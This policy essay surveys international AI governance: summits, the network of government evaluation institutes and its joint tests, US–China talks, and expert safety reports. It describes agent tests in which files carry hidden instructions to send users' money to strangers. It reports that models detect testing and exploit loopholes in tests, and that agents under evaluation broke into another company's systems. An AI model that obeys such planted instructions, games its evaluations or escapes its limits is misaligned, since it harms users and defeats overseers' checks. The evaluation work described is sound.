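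Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large technology companies, thought the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reported that she saw evidence of this in the wide support for the New Delhi Declaration, especially from the United States. Her view may explain the American signature, but it is less convincing for Cuba, Iran and Russia, which also signed and have no obvious reason to please American developers. Britain and South Korea also wanted investment from AI companies and still produced the two most detailed sets of texts on safety, so commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation.

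Attendance therefore plays a fairly small role. The number of participants has almost no effect on its own. The Seoul ministers wrote the most detailed text on severe risk, even though it had more than twice as many endorsers as the leaders' text. The make-up of the negotiating group can matter. The best example is the second day at Bletchley Park, although the hosts had chosen both the group and the topic. Merely being at the venue seems to matter least. China had only a limited presence in New Delhi, according to DGA Group, but was still willing to endorse the declaration. The declaration does not contain the word "safety", although safety advocates attended in large numbers.

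## Government evaluation bodies and their own network

Evaluation bodies have continued to work together outside the summit negotiations, though the Paris and New Delhi declarations do not mention them. Ten of them belong to a network that holds its own meetings, often alongside a scientific conference, and publishes test reports and guidance instead of declarations.

The British institute was the first, and grew out of a taskforce the government set up in 2023, several months before the Bletchley Park summit. The Atlantic Council noted that by the Seoul summit in May 2024, the United States, Japan and Singapore also had institutes and the EU had an AI Office with a safety unit. Some governments gave the task to existing organisations. According to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, Singapore chose a research centre that had opened in 2022, and the European Commission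 added the task to the duties of the AI Office, which was designed mainly to enforce the EU's AI Act.

On 21 May 2024 the leaders in Seoul agreed to connect these bodies. The annex to their declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), records a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". Under the statement, governments "may" create tests and datasets together, monitor incidents and share information about what models can do. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* notes that the statement defined no specific goals or mechanisms, so the institutes had to work those out themselves.

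The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul statement but are not separate members. The Network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) sets four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

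### Ten members with different jobs

The members differ in budget, legal position and how much testing they do. The budgets below come from CFG and date from 2024, so they give only a rough idea of size today. The last two columns use data from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which records each member's role in the Network's three joint tests.

| Member | Institution or parent body | Budget in 2024 | Main work and powers | Joint tests led | Joint tests in which it ran models |
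|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | – | Testing and guidance | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Analysis and advice on reporting results | 0 | 0 |
| European Union | AI Office, part of the European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Enforces the AI Act; evaluates general-purpose models | 0 | 1 |
| France | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | Unclear | Develops and runs evaluations | 0 | 1 |
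| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | Testing methods, possible standards, international coordination | 1 | 1 |
| Kenya | Kenya AI Safety Institute | – | Permanent team, but no dedicated computing power on the public record | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | US$37 million to set up, in 2022 | Testing and research on safe design | 3 | 3 |
| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | – | Policy research; evaluates models and systems | 0 | 1 |
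| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Over £100 million | Tests models before and after release | 3 | 3 |
| United States | NIST, the national standards agency | US$10 million for 2024/25 | Tests models under voluntary agreements; writes guidelines | 1 | 1 |

*A dash means that CFG gives no figure.*

Money alone does not explain who leads. Singapore started with less than the EU but has led part of every joint test.

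CFG identified the EU AI Office as the only body with regulatory powers and doubted that it could also do the work of a safety institute. Developers may be more guarded with an office that can penalise them. In September 2024, more than 100 days after its launch, the AI Office had no head for its safety unit. It has since gained some practical experience. In July 2025 it was one of three members that ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

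The US centre has agreements with the major American developers but little formal authority. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system under which developers can give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST, the centre's parent agency, only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether this access will feed into the centre's tests or run parallel to them.

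### Three joint tests

The Network published its first joint test, a pilot, at the launch. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks (standard sets of questions). Korea AISI lists them as GSM8K (school mathematics), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages). The American institute ran MMMLU in 14 languages, and the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The institutes also found that small changes in method can change the results considerably.

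The second test examined whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. The Network presented it in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025, as the summit there was ending (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), describes the procedure. The testers began with 699 English prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Members helped translate them into nine languages, from French to Telugu. Singapore put the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers then checked its judgements.

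Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English, but the results were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions. The judge model and the human reviewers disagreed most often in Japanese, where they differed in 18.9% of cases.

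In July 2025 the Network published a third test, of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the scoring. When a user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, the agent passed only if it refused outright. In other tasks the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed these tasks if it ignored the hidden instruction and failed if it refused the harmless request. All the tools were simulated.

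UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that the agents passed only about 40% of the tasks even in English. The best results, for a few combinations of model and risk, were 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier test of conversations. The two tests used different models and topics, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The two judge models' ratings differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages.

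In the cybersecurity part, led by the UK institute, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU varied the settings of two other models. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process on each attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, hardly improved its success. The agents also ran into bugs in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some failures may be due to faulty tests rather than weak models.

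These tests are better evidence about how to test models than about which models are safe. The members ran them mainly to improve their methods, the datasets were small, and the language results came from a single run. The models, particularly the agents, are also old now.

Adan and colleagues use the reports to examine who controls a joint test. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya moved from checking answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and set the rules for scoring them. Canada, a much richer country, did not run models either, so national income does not fully explain this division of work. Kenya or Canada may have chosen its role, and the reports may leave out some of the work. Still, an institute that has never run the models would struggle to repeat a test to check a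 surprising result.

The United States helped lead the pilot but did not take part in the test of agents. Adan and colleagues found no further joint test published by October 2026, more than a year later.

### A new name and the first guidance

The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. There they confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that the UK institute became the network's coordinator.

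The following February, days before the New Delhi summit, the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions. The members agreed, for instance, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, report its uncertainties and describe it in enough detail for others to repeat it. They had not settled whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the capability being measured could lead to real harm. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* announced that the members would meet again in New Delhi and that Britain would lead work on more detailed guidance.

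The guidance appeared in July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul alongside another research conference. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can score, often with a language model as the judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) sets out roughly these steps:

1. Decide why the evaluation is needed and define exactly what it should measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions.
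2. Choose benchmarks that measure it. If all the leading models score near the top, a benchmark cannot tell them apart, and if a model has seen the questions in training, its score may be too high.
3. Decide how to put the questions and score the answers. If a language model does the scoring, compare a sample of its judgements with those of people.
4. Adjust the prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do, a process called elicitation.
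5. Start with a small run to catch errors, then run the full test. Keep the complete logs, the model version and all the settings.
6. Read transcripts to find out whether the model misunderstood the task, cheated by looking up answers online, or showed signs of recognising that it was in a test.

The Network says one of the most common and consequential errors in elicitation is adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. The prompts then fit those particular questions, and the score comes out too high. The remedy is to divide the questions into three separate sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for first experiments, 146 for adjusting the prompts and the last 50 only for the final score.

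But 50 questions do not give a precise result. A model that answers 42 correctly scores 84%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 92%. The Canadian institute explains in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that even with 100 questions, scores of 83 and 87 may not show a real difference between two models. The Network therefore treats the proportions as a rule of thumb and cares more about the number of questions in each set.

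The guidance does not cover building new tests, interpreting results, testing agents or attacking a model's safeguards, according to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It also omits studies of whether AI makes people better at a task, which are important for judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Members published separate posts on some of the remaining questions, such as what to test first when money is short. They plan to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

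### Retreat from safety, or a focus on measurement?

The Network's public description of its purpose changed along with its name. In 2024 the members said they wanted to understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced the new name, is about rigorous measurement, public trust and the adoption of AI. The word "safety" appears in it only as part of the Network's old name, and "risk" does not appear at all.

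People who see a retreat can also point to the guidance, which leaves out one of the original priorities, shared ways of interpreting tests. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* recommended early on that the Network seek agreement on what companies' safety frameworks should contain, but the guidance does not cover that either. The American account of the Network is openly political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the aims of US participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

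The new name may instead describe what the members were already doing. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the change as a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable evaluation. The joint tests in 2025, before the change, already focused mainly on methods. Members also still test dangerous capabilities on their own, as the UK institute did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Careful measurement helps safety whatever the Network is called, because a badly designed test can miss a dangerous ability.

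The second reading fits the technical work better, although the first fits the stated purpose. The methods in the guidance would help a government looking for dangerous capabilities as much as a company choosing a chatbot, but the Network no longer commits to putting the government's use first. Its two best-known members had already removed "safety" from their names, and a neutral title probably made it easier for the US centre to stay. The centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST wrote that the resulting points of agreement reflected much of its work. If the alternative was a safety network without the United States, the new name may have been a reasonable concession, although the members have not given this as their reason.

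### What members share and what they withhold

Both the Seoul statement and the Network's mission statement call for sharing information "as appropriate", which leaves each institute to decide what to share. The decision is hardest for the British and American bodies, because they have the best access to unreleased models. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that for any information useful to other members, the two bodies ask whether sharing it could expose a developer's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or misuse existing ones.

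| Information | Thurnherr's proposal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards and software, lessons from running an institute | Share by default | Useful to others and low risk |
| Detailed test methods, results once a model is out | Decide case by case | Methods could help attackers, and developers may object to publicity |
| Results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Do not share with the whole Network by default; perhaps share with particular allies | A leak could help competitors or criminals and cost the institute the developers' trust |

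The members share a lot in the first category. Britain has released testing software called Inspect, Singapore has released a counterpart called Moonshot, and the datasets from the language test are public. But the members are careful with results. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but don't say which model got which scores, although anyone can download both models.

The Canadian institute favours openness by default, with three exceptions: datasets that contain dangerous knowledge, methods for bypassing safeguards, and test questions that developers could use in training. Evaluators could send the sensitive findings to the developer concerned and to trusted bodies such as the Network's members. An institute in Nairobi, for example, could then learn of unpublished methods that attackers use to bypass a model's safeguards.

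However, Thurnherr would withhold the information most valuable to such an institute, which is a warning before the model comes out. She argues that while access is voluntary, a developer that loses trust in the British institute can stop giving it models, and then nobody in the Network learns anything. If warnings are withheld, countries that have no developers of their own may discover a dangerous capability only when their citizens can already use it. A law requiring developers to provide access would weaken the argument for withholding results, though the danger of leaks would remain.

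Some institutes therefore cooperate in pairs. The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 people attending. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026) that the Koreans presented their work on attacking models that handle images and sound as well as text. The Japanese described a project to build safety benchmarks for AI used in Japan, and the two sides discussed testing across languages and cultures. They wanted to lay the basis for regular exchange but announced no signed agreement or plan for joint work. The Japanese institute also has memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic and OpenAI.

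### China and India

Neither China nor India belongs to the Network, although both have founded their own bodies. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 as a hub for research at universities and other partner institutions. China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, around the time of the Paris summit in February. The association brings together existing universities and research institutes.

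In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems at a UN-organised AI summit in Geneva. According to Tanner and colleagues, the academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing capabilities and benchmarks. The initiative is open to more organisations than the Network, whose membership has not changed since its launch, but inviting organisations to pool resources is a much smaller step than completing a joint test.

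The initiative could let countries outside the Network take part in testing. It could also lead to two sets of benchmarks whose results are hard to compare, since even small differences in method affect scores. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some experts thought that China and the United States might split over standards for AI agents. However, the Network's guidance is public, so Chinese evaluators can use the same methods without joining.

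India's absence has already had a practical effect. The test of agents included Hindi and Telugu, both widely spoken in India, but no Indian institute took part. The judge models' results differed most from those of human reviewers in these two languages and Kiswahili. An Indian member could have helped find out why, but membership alone would not have fixed the scoring. Kenya took part, but Singapore supplied the scoring rules, and Kiswahili still had the same problem.

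## Delegations with and without evaluators

Governments that run joint tests through the Network do not always bring their testers to negotiations. The best-documented case is the American delegation to the Paris summit in February 2025.

### The American delegation to Paris

In the week before the summit, Reuters reported in *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation won't include AI Safety Institute staff* that Vice President J. D. Vance would travel to Paris without any technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute, as the US centre was then called. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, would send Lynne Parker, its principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser on AI. The administration had cancelled trips by officials from the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department, including representatives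 of the institute, which is part of the Commerce Department.

The sourcing is uneven. Two people close to Washington's plans, and a third who had been briefed on them, told Reuters that no technical staff from the institute would go. The first two, who spoke anonymously, also said the trips had been cancelled. Only the names of Parker and Krishnan came from an official spokesperson. The institute did not immediately comment, and neither department immediately replied to questions. The article described plans several days before the summit, so it does not show who attended on 10 and 11 February.

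The delegation had some technical knowledge, since Parker is a computer scientist, but it included no one from the government team that had tested unreleased frontier models a few months earlier.

The United States also chaired the Network at the time. Reuters' sources expected the Network to be present in Paris and said American delegates could join its discussions. A White House adviser might therefore have had to represent the United States as chair at a meeting of testers.

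### Transition or signal?

People close to the plans thought the absence probably reflected a Commerce Department still in transition after the inauguration on 20 January, three weeks before the summit opened. The institute had no director, and it was unclear what the new administration wanted to do with it.

A more political reading is that the US government was deliberately signalling a retreat from safety testing. President Trump had already revoked an executive order on AI from his predecessor, Joe Biden, under whom the institute was founded. Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. OSTP was also serving a new administration, yet it sent people. The institute's staff already had trips planned, so someone must have decided to cancel them.

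But Reuters learned of the decision from anonymous sources who played it down, not from an announcement, which makes it less likely that the decision was meant as a signal. The testers were not singled out either, because Homeland Security officials also had their trips cancelled. This also weakens the sources' version of the transition explanation. Disorder at the Commerce Department cannot explain why Homeland Security officials stayed home, unless their department was in a similar state.

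On this evidence, the administration probably filled the delegation with people from the White House and did not think testers important enough to keep on it. Their absence would then suggest that testing was a low priority in February 2025, rather than that the administration was hostile to it. A dated internal message explaining the cancellations would be much better evidence than Vance's speech, which he gave after the decision.

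### The US centre since Paris

The administration apparently does not want to end government testing, since it has had almost two years to do so and has not. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in 2024. The Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025 but kept it within NIST. In May 2026 the renamed centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment, as Tanner and colleagues report.

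Its authority within the government has grown less than its access to companies. Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives NIST only a consultative role in the government's early access to models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are in charge. Officials use a classified process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or permit system.

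Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing. The access lasts up to 30 days, and its only stated purpose is to identify whether a model is covered. A developer could therefore give the same unreleased model to the centre under its own agreement and to the security agencies under the order, and the two groups might never compare their findings.

The order also puts the Treasury in charge of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which is to coordinate voluntary efforts by companies and critical infrastructure operators to find and fix software flaws. Three days later, Trump signed a national security memorandum that proposed a reserve of AI specialists from the private sector. The centre is thus one of several places where the administration is gathering technical knowledge, and the others are closer to the security agencies.

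This arrangement affects who could usefully join a delegation. The centre's staff know how to test a model and what their own tests found. Officials at the Treasury and the security agencies may know about models that developers have shown only to them. But much of that knowledge will be classified, so they would find it hard to use in talks with foreign governments.

### Who spoke in New Delhi and at the UN

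OSTP, which makes policy and does not test models, again supplied the main American speakers at the two large meetings of 2026. Its director, Michael Kratsios, headed the delegation to New Delhi in February. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at OSTP, spoke at the UN Dialogue in July and emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

The centre's work did come up in New Delhi. Brookings mentions the American export programmes promoted at the summit alongside the centre's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims to develop secure standards that let AI agents work together. Brookings does not say whether anyone from the centre was there to explain the initiative. The centre's staff had another reason to travel because the Network had planned to meet in New Delhi, but attending that meeting would not have made them part of the delegation.

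New Delhi may be a better test of the two explanations than Paris, because by February 2026 the Commerce Department had had more than a year to settle down. Including testers in the delegation would support the view that their absence from Paris was an accident of timing, while leaving them out again would suggest that the administration prefers to keep testing and diplomacy apart.

Roberto Viola, who spoke for the European Union at the UN Dialogue, heads the European Commission department that includes the AI Office, so the EU's own evaluators work under him. Tanner and colleagues report that he called for independent scientific evidence that governments could trust and warned them against competing to lower their standards. His remarks and Strickland's probably differed because each official presented a position that colleagues at home had already settled, rather than because of the jobs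 they held.

Comparing the British, French, Chinese and Indian delegations would require full lists with job titles. An outsider cannot tell from the name of the minister leading a delegation whether a tester was advising them. Wu Zhaohui's post in China's science ministry, for example, suggests some familiarity with the subject, but does not show who accompanied him to Bletchley Park. Britain, France and India have each hosted a summit, and a host's testers can attend or help prepare without joining a travelling delegation.

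Some governments also had few testers to send. India had announced its safety institute less than two weeks before the Paris summit, and China's counterpart was about as new, so an Indian or Chinese delegation without evaluators would not have been unusual. The American case stands out because the US institute had already tested unreleased models and had planned to send staff.

### Geneva, 2024: two different conversations

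The United States and China sent mismatched delegations to their first official dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024 under the Biden administration. According to Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. The Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. The dialogue made no meaningful progress.

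In Geneva, the American experts could explain a dangerous capability in detail, but the Chinese delegation had no equally specialised experts to discuss it with. The Chinese side cared about chips, and the American experts were badly placed to answer a demand about them. The meeting is evidence that sending technical people is not enough when the other government has sent people to negotiate about something else.

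Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks conditions have improved since then. The Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. China now has researchers who could discuss such results with American testers, if both governments arranged for them to meet.

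Singer would start with how to test models for extreme risks, because both countries' methods are immature and largely unstandardised. The two sides could compare ways of organising "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. He opposes sharing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from models, or specialised biological knowledge that could increase the risks. He wants the American government to work closely with frontier developers, partly so that officials do not accidentally give away company or national secrets. He also rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

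Telling a harmless description of a test from a dangerous one takes detailed knowledge of the test, which is a practical reason to have evaluators nearby even if diplomats do all the talking.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments announced talks on AI safety. The next substantial conversation took place in New York on 20 September, alongside trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American one, accompanied by US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trade officials therefore led both delegations. The article names nobody else, but technical staff may have been present, since senior negotiators rarely travel without advisers.

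The two governments described the meeting a little differently. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. For the US, Bessent spoke of a successful engagement on trade and AI, and he and Greer had discussed setting up a formal dialogue, according to Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026).

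That dialogue was one result of Xi's state visit to Washington later in the week. The governments also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would next meet by November and said both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), refers to "artificial intelligence" and gives November as the date of the next round.

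| Meeting | American side | Chinese side | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 2024 | Technical experts | Foreign-policy experts | No meaningful progress |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Bessent and Greer | He Lifeng | Discussion of a formal dialogue |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump | Xi | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump | Xi | Agreement on human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent |

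Both governments put senior economic officials in charge of the 2026 talks, which avoided the mismatch of Geneva. But the trade setting raises the issue of chips again. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The US centre is part of that department, so if its testers joined the dialogue, their Chinese counterparts would be discussing safety with employees of the department that restricts China's chip supply.

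On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US centre does this work, but the Treasury was leading the talks. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed, more specifically, that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

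It is less certain whether the promised dialogue took place. The AsiaOne article does not mention a separate session in Shenzhen. A photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still gave November as the date of the next round. Neither report establishes that the round was held or identifies who would attend.

Politicians and trade officials reached more agreements in 2026 than technical experts had in Geneva in 2024. This is a reason not to assume that experts make talks succeed, but too much else changed between those years to conclude that experts get in the way. The 2026 agreements were also easy ones because the governments have postponed the difficult details. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would report. As late as 17 November, public statements did not say who would staff it, according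 to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Chinese negotiators seem to have seen the same gap. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the commentary account 玉渊谭天, cites a person involved on the Chinese side who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The account expected them to discuss what counts as a major risk, which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control, and how quickly each side must report an incident. Bessent and He could settle a reporting deadline themselves, but they would need help from people who have watched models misbehave in tests to define a serious loss of control.

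### Which topics could make progress

Shortly before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who did the research at the institute GovAI, published a survey of 13 people on what official US–China talks about AI safety could achieve. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six were AI safety specialists or participants in unofficial "Track II" dialogues between experts from the two countries.

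Each person rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5, once for feasibility and once for value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress, given the many ways such talks fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on the topics would be valuable, but they disagreed about what was possible. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which the Biden administration had already reached an agreement with China, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The unofficial experts were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

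Four topics did best on feasibility and value combined:

- the danger that current or near-future models help someone build or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups;
- nuclear risk.

With so few respondents, the exact ranking means little. If one of the seven former officials changed a rating from 5 to 1 on the five-point scale, the group's average would fall by almost 0.6 points. Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and referrals, and the government group was entirely American, so the survey cannot show what Chinese officials consider feasible. The gap between the groups is more believable than the ranking because it appears on almost every topic. It also has a plausible cause, since the former officials had seen official talks fail, while the unofficial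 experts had mostly worked where nobody had to commit a government to anything.

Kimmel thinks weapons misuse, biosecurity and non-state actors scored well because the two governments' interests generally align there and the threats can be discussed technically. He proposes a working group that would begin with exchanges of information that require little from either government and gradually move to closer cooperation. The ranking therefore gives some support to including evaluators in the talks, at least on misuse and biosecurity, where officials would want to know what current models can do. But on nuclear risk, an agreement about who may order a launch depends much more on military commanders and diplomats than on test results.

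Governments could also get technical advice without changing their delegations. After the May meeting in Beijing, Washington asked for public comments on its new Board of Trade with China. Kimmel suggests doing the same for AI safety, so that developers, academics and safety organisations could say which problems need the other government's cooperation and what early signs of danger they see in new models.

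Several of the failures that Kimmel describes had nothing to do with technical knowledge. China suspended dialogues with the United States on military affairs, law enforcement and climate after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2015 the two countries promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, but neither trusted the other to judge what an intrusion was for. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

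## Expert reports in place of experts in the room

A government that doesn't send its testers to a summit can still give its negotiators technical reports to read. Two groups of scientists write reports for this purpose. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit series, and a version has come out for every summit since Seoul. The UN Panel reports to the UN Dialogue. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

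| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
| Experts | More than 30 writers; over 100 contributors in all | 40 members |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Voted on the list of members |
| Secretariat | UK institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
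| Scope | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI |
| Latest main report | February 2026 | July 2026 |

### How the safety report is made

The countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Bengio's team presented an interim version in Seoul and published the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. In it, Bengio thanked the British government for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence. The field moves too fast for one report a year, so the team also issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The second edition followed in early February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

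Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the review process. The writers, most of them from universities and research organisations, first send early drafts to specialists. A consolidated draft then goes to government-nominated advisers, senior academics, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers decide which comments to accept, so a government can object to a sentence but, unlike in a declaration, cannot strike it out.

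Governments have nominated people with very different backgrounds. For the 2025 edition, India chose a professor of data science, Japan someone from Sony, and the United States an official of the Commerce Department. Only the EU's adviser listed a testing body, the AI Office, as his employer. Testers are more visible in the secretariat, where the UK institute had nine staff for the 2026 edition and Mila had five. The secretariat organises the work, so it would be wrong to treat the report as the institute's own view.

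### What the 2026 edition found about testing

Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often detect when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests. Suppose a model refuses to help with a weapon when the request looks like an exam question, but helps when it looks like a customer's message. The testers would record a pass, and the dangerous ability would reach the public.

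They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards. Test tasks are tidier than real work, so good scores often exaggerate a model's usefulness. The tests can also miss dangers. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. A promise to test before release, like the one from the second day at Bletchley Park, therefore offers less protection than it seemed to in 2023.

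The edition uses evidence published before December 2025. In it, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, a judgement that soon needed updating. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, which its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises. The Panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

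Strictly speaking, the two judgements are compatible. Bengio and colleagues meant a situation with no clear path to regaining control, and people did stop this incident. The Panel's definition covers any case in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Even so, a negotiator who relied on the February edition in the autumn would have been poorly prepared.

### Who backed each edition

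Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists advisers nominated by 29 countries and the same three organisations. Only the United States is on the first list but not the second, and China is on both.

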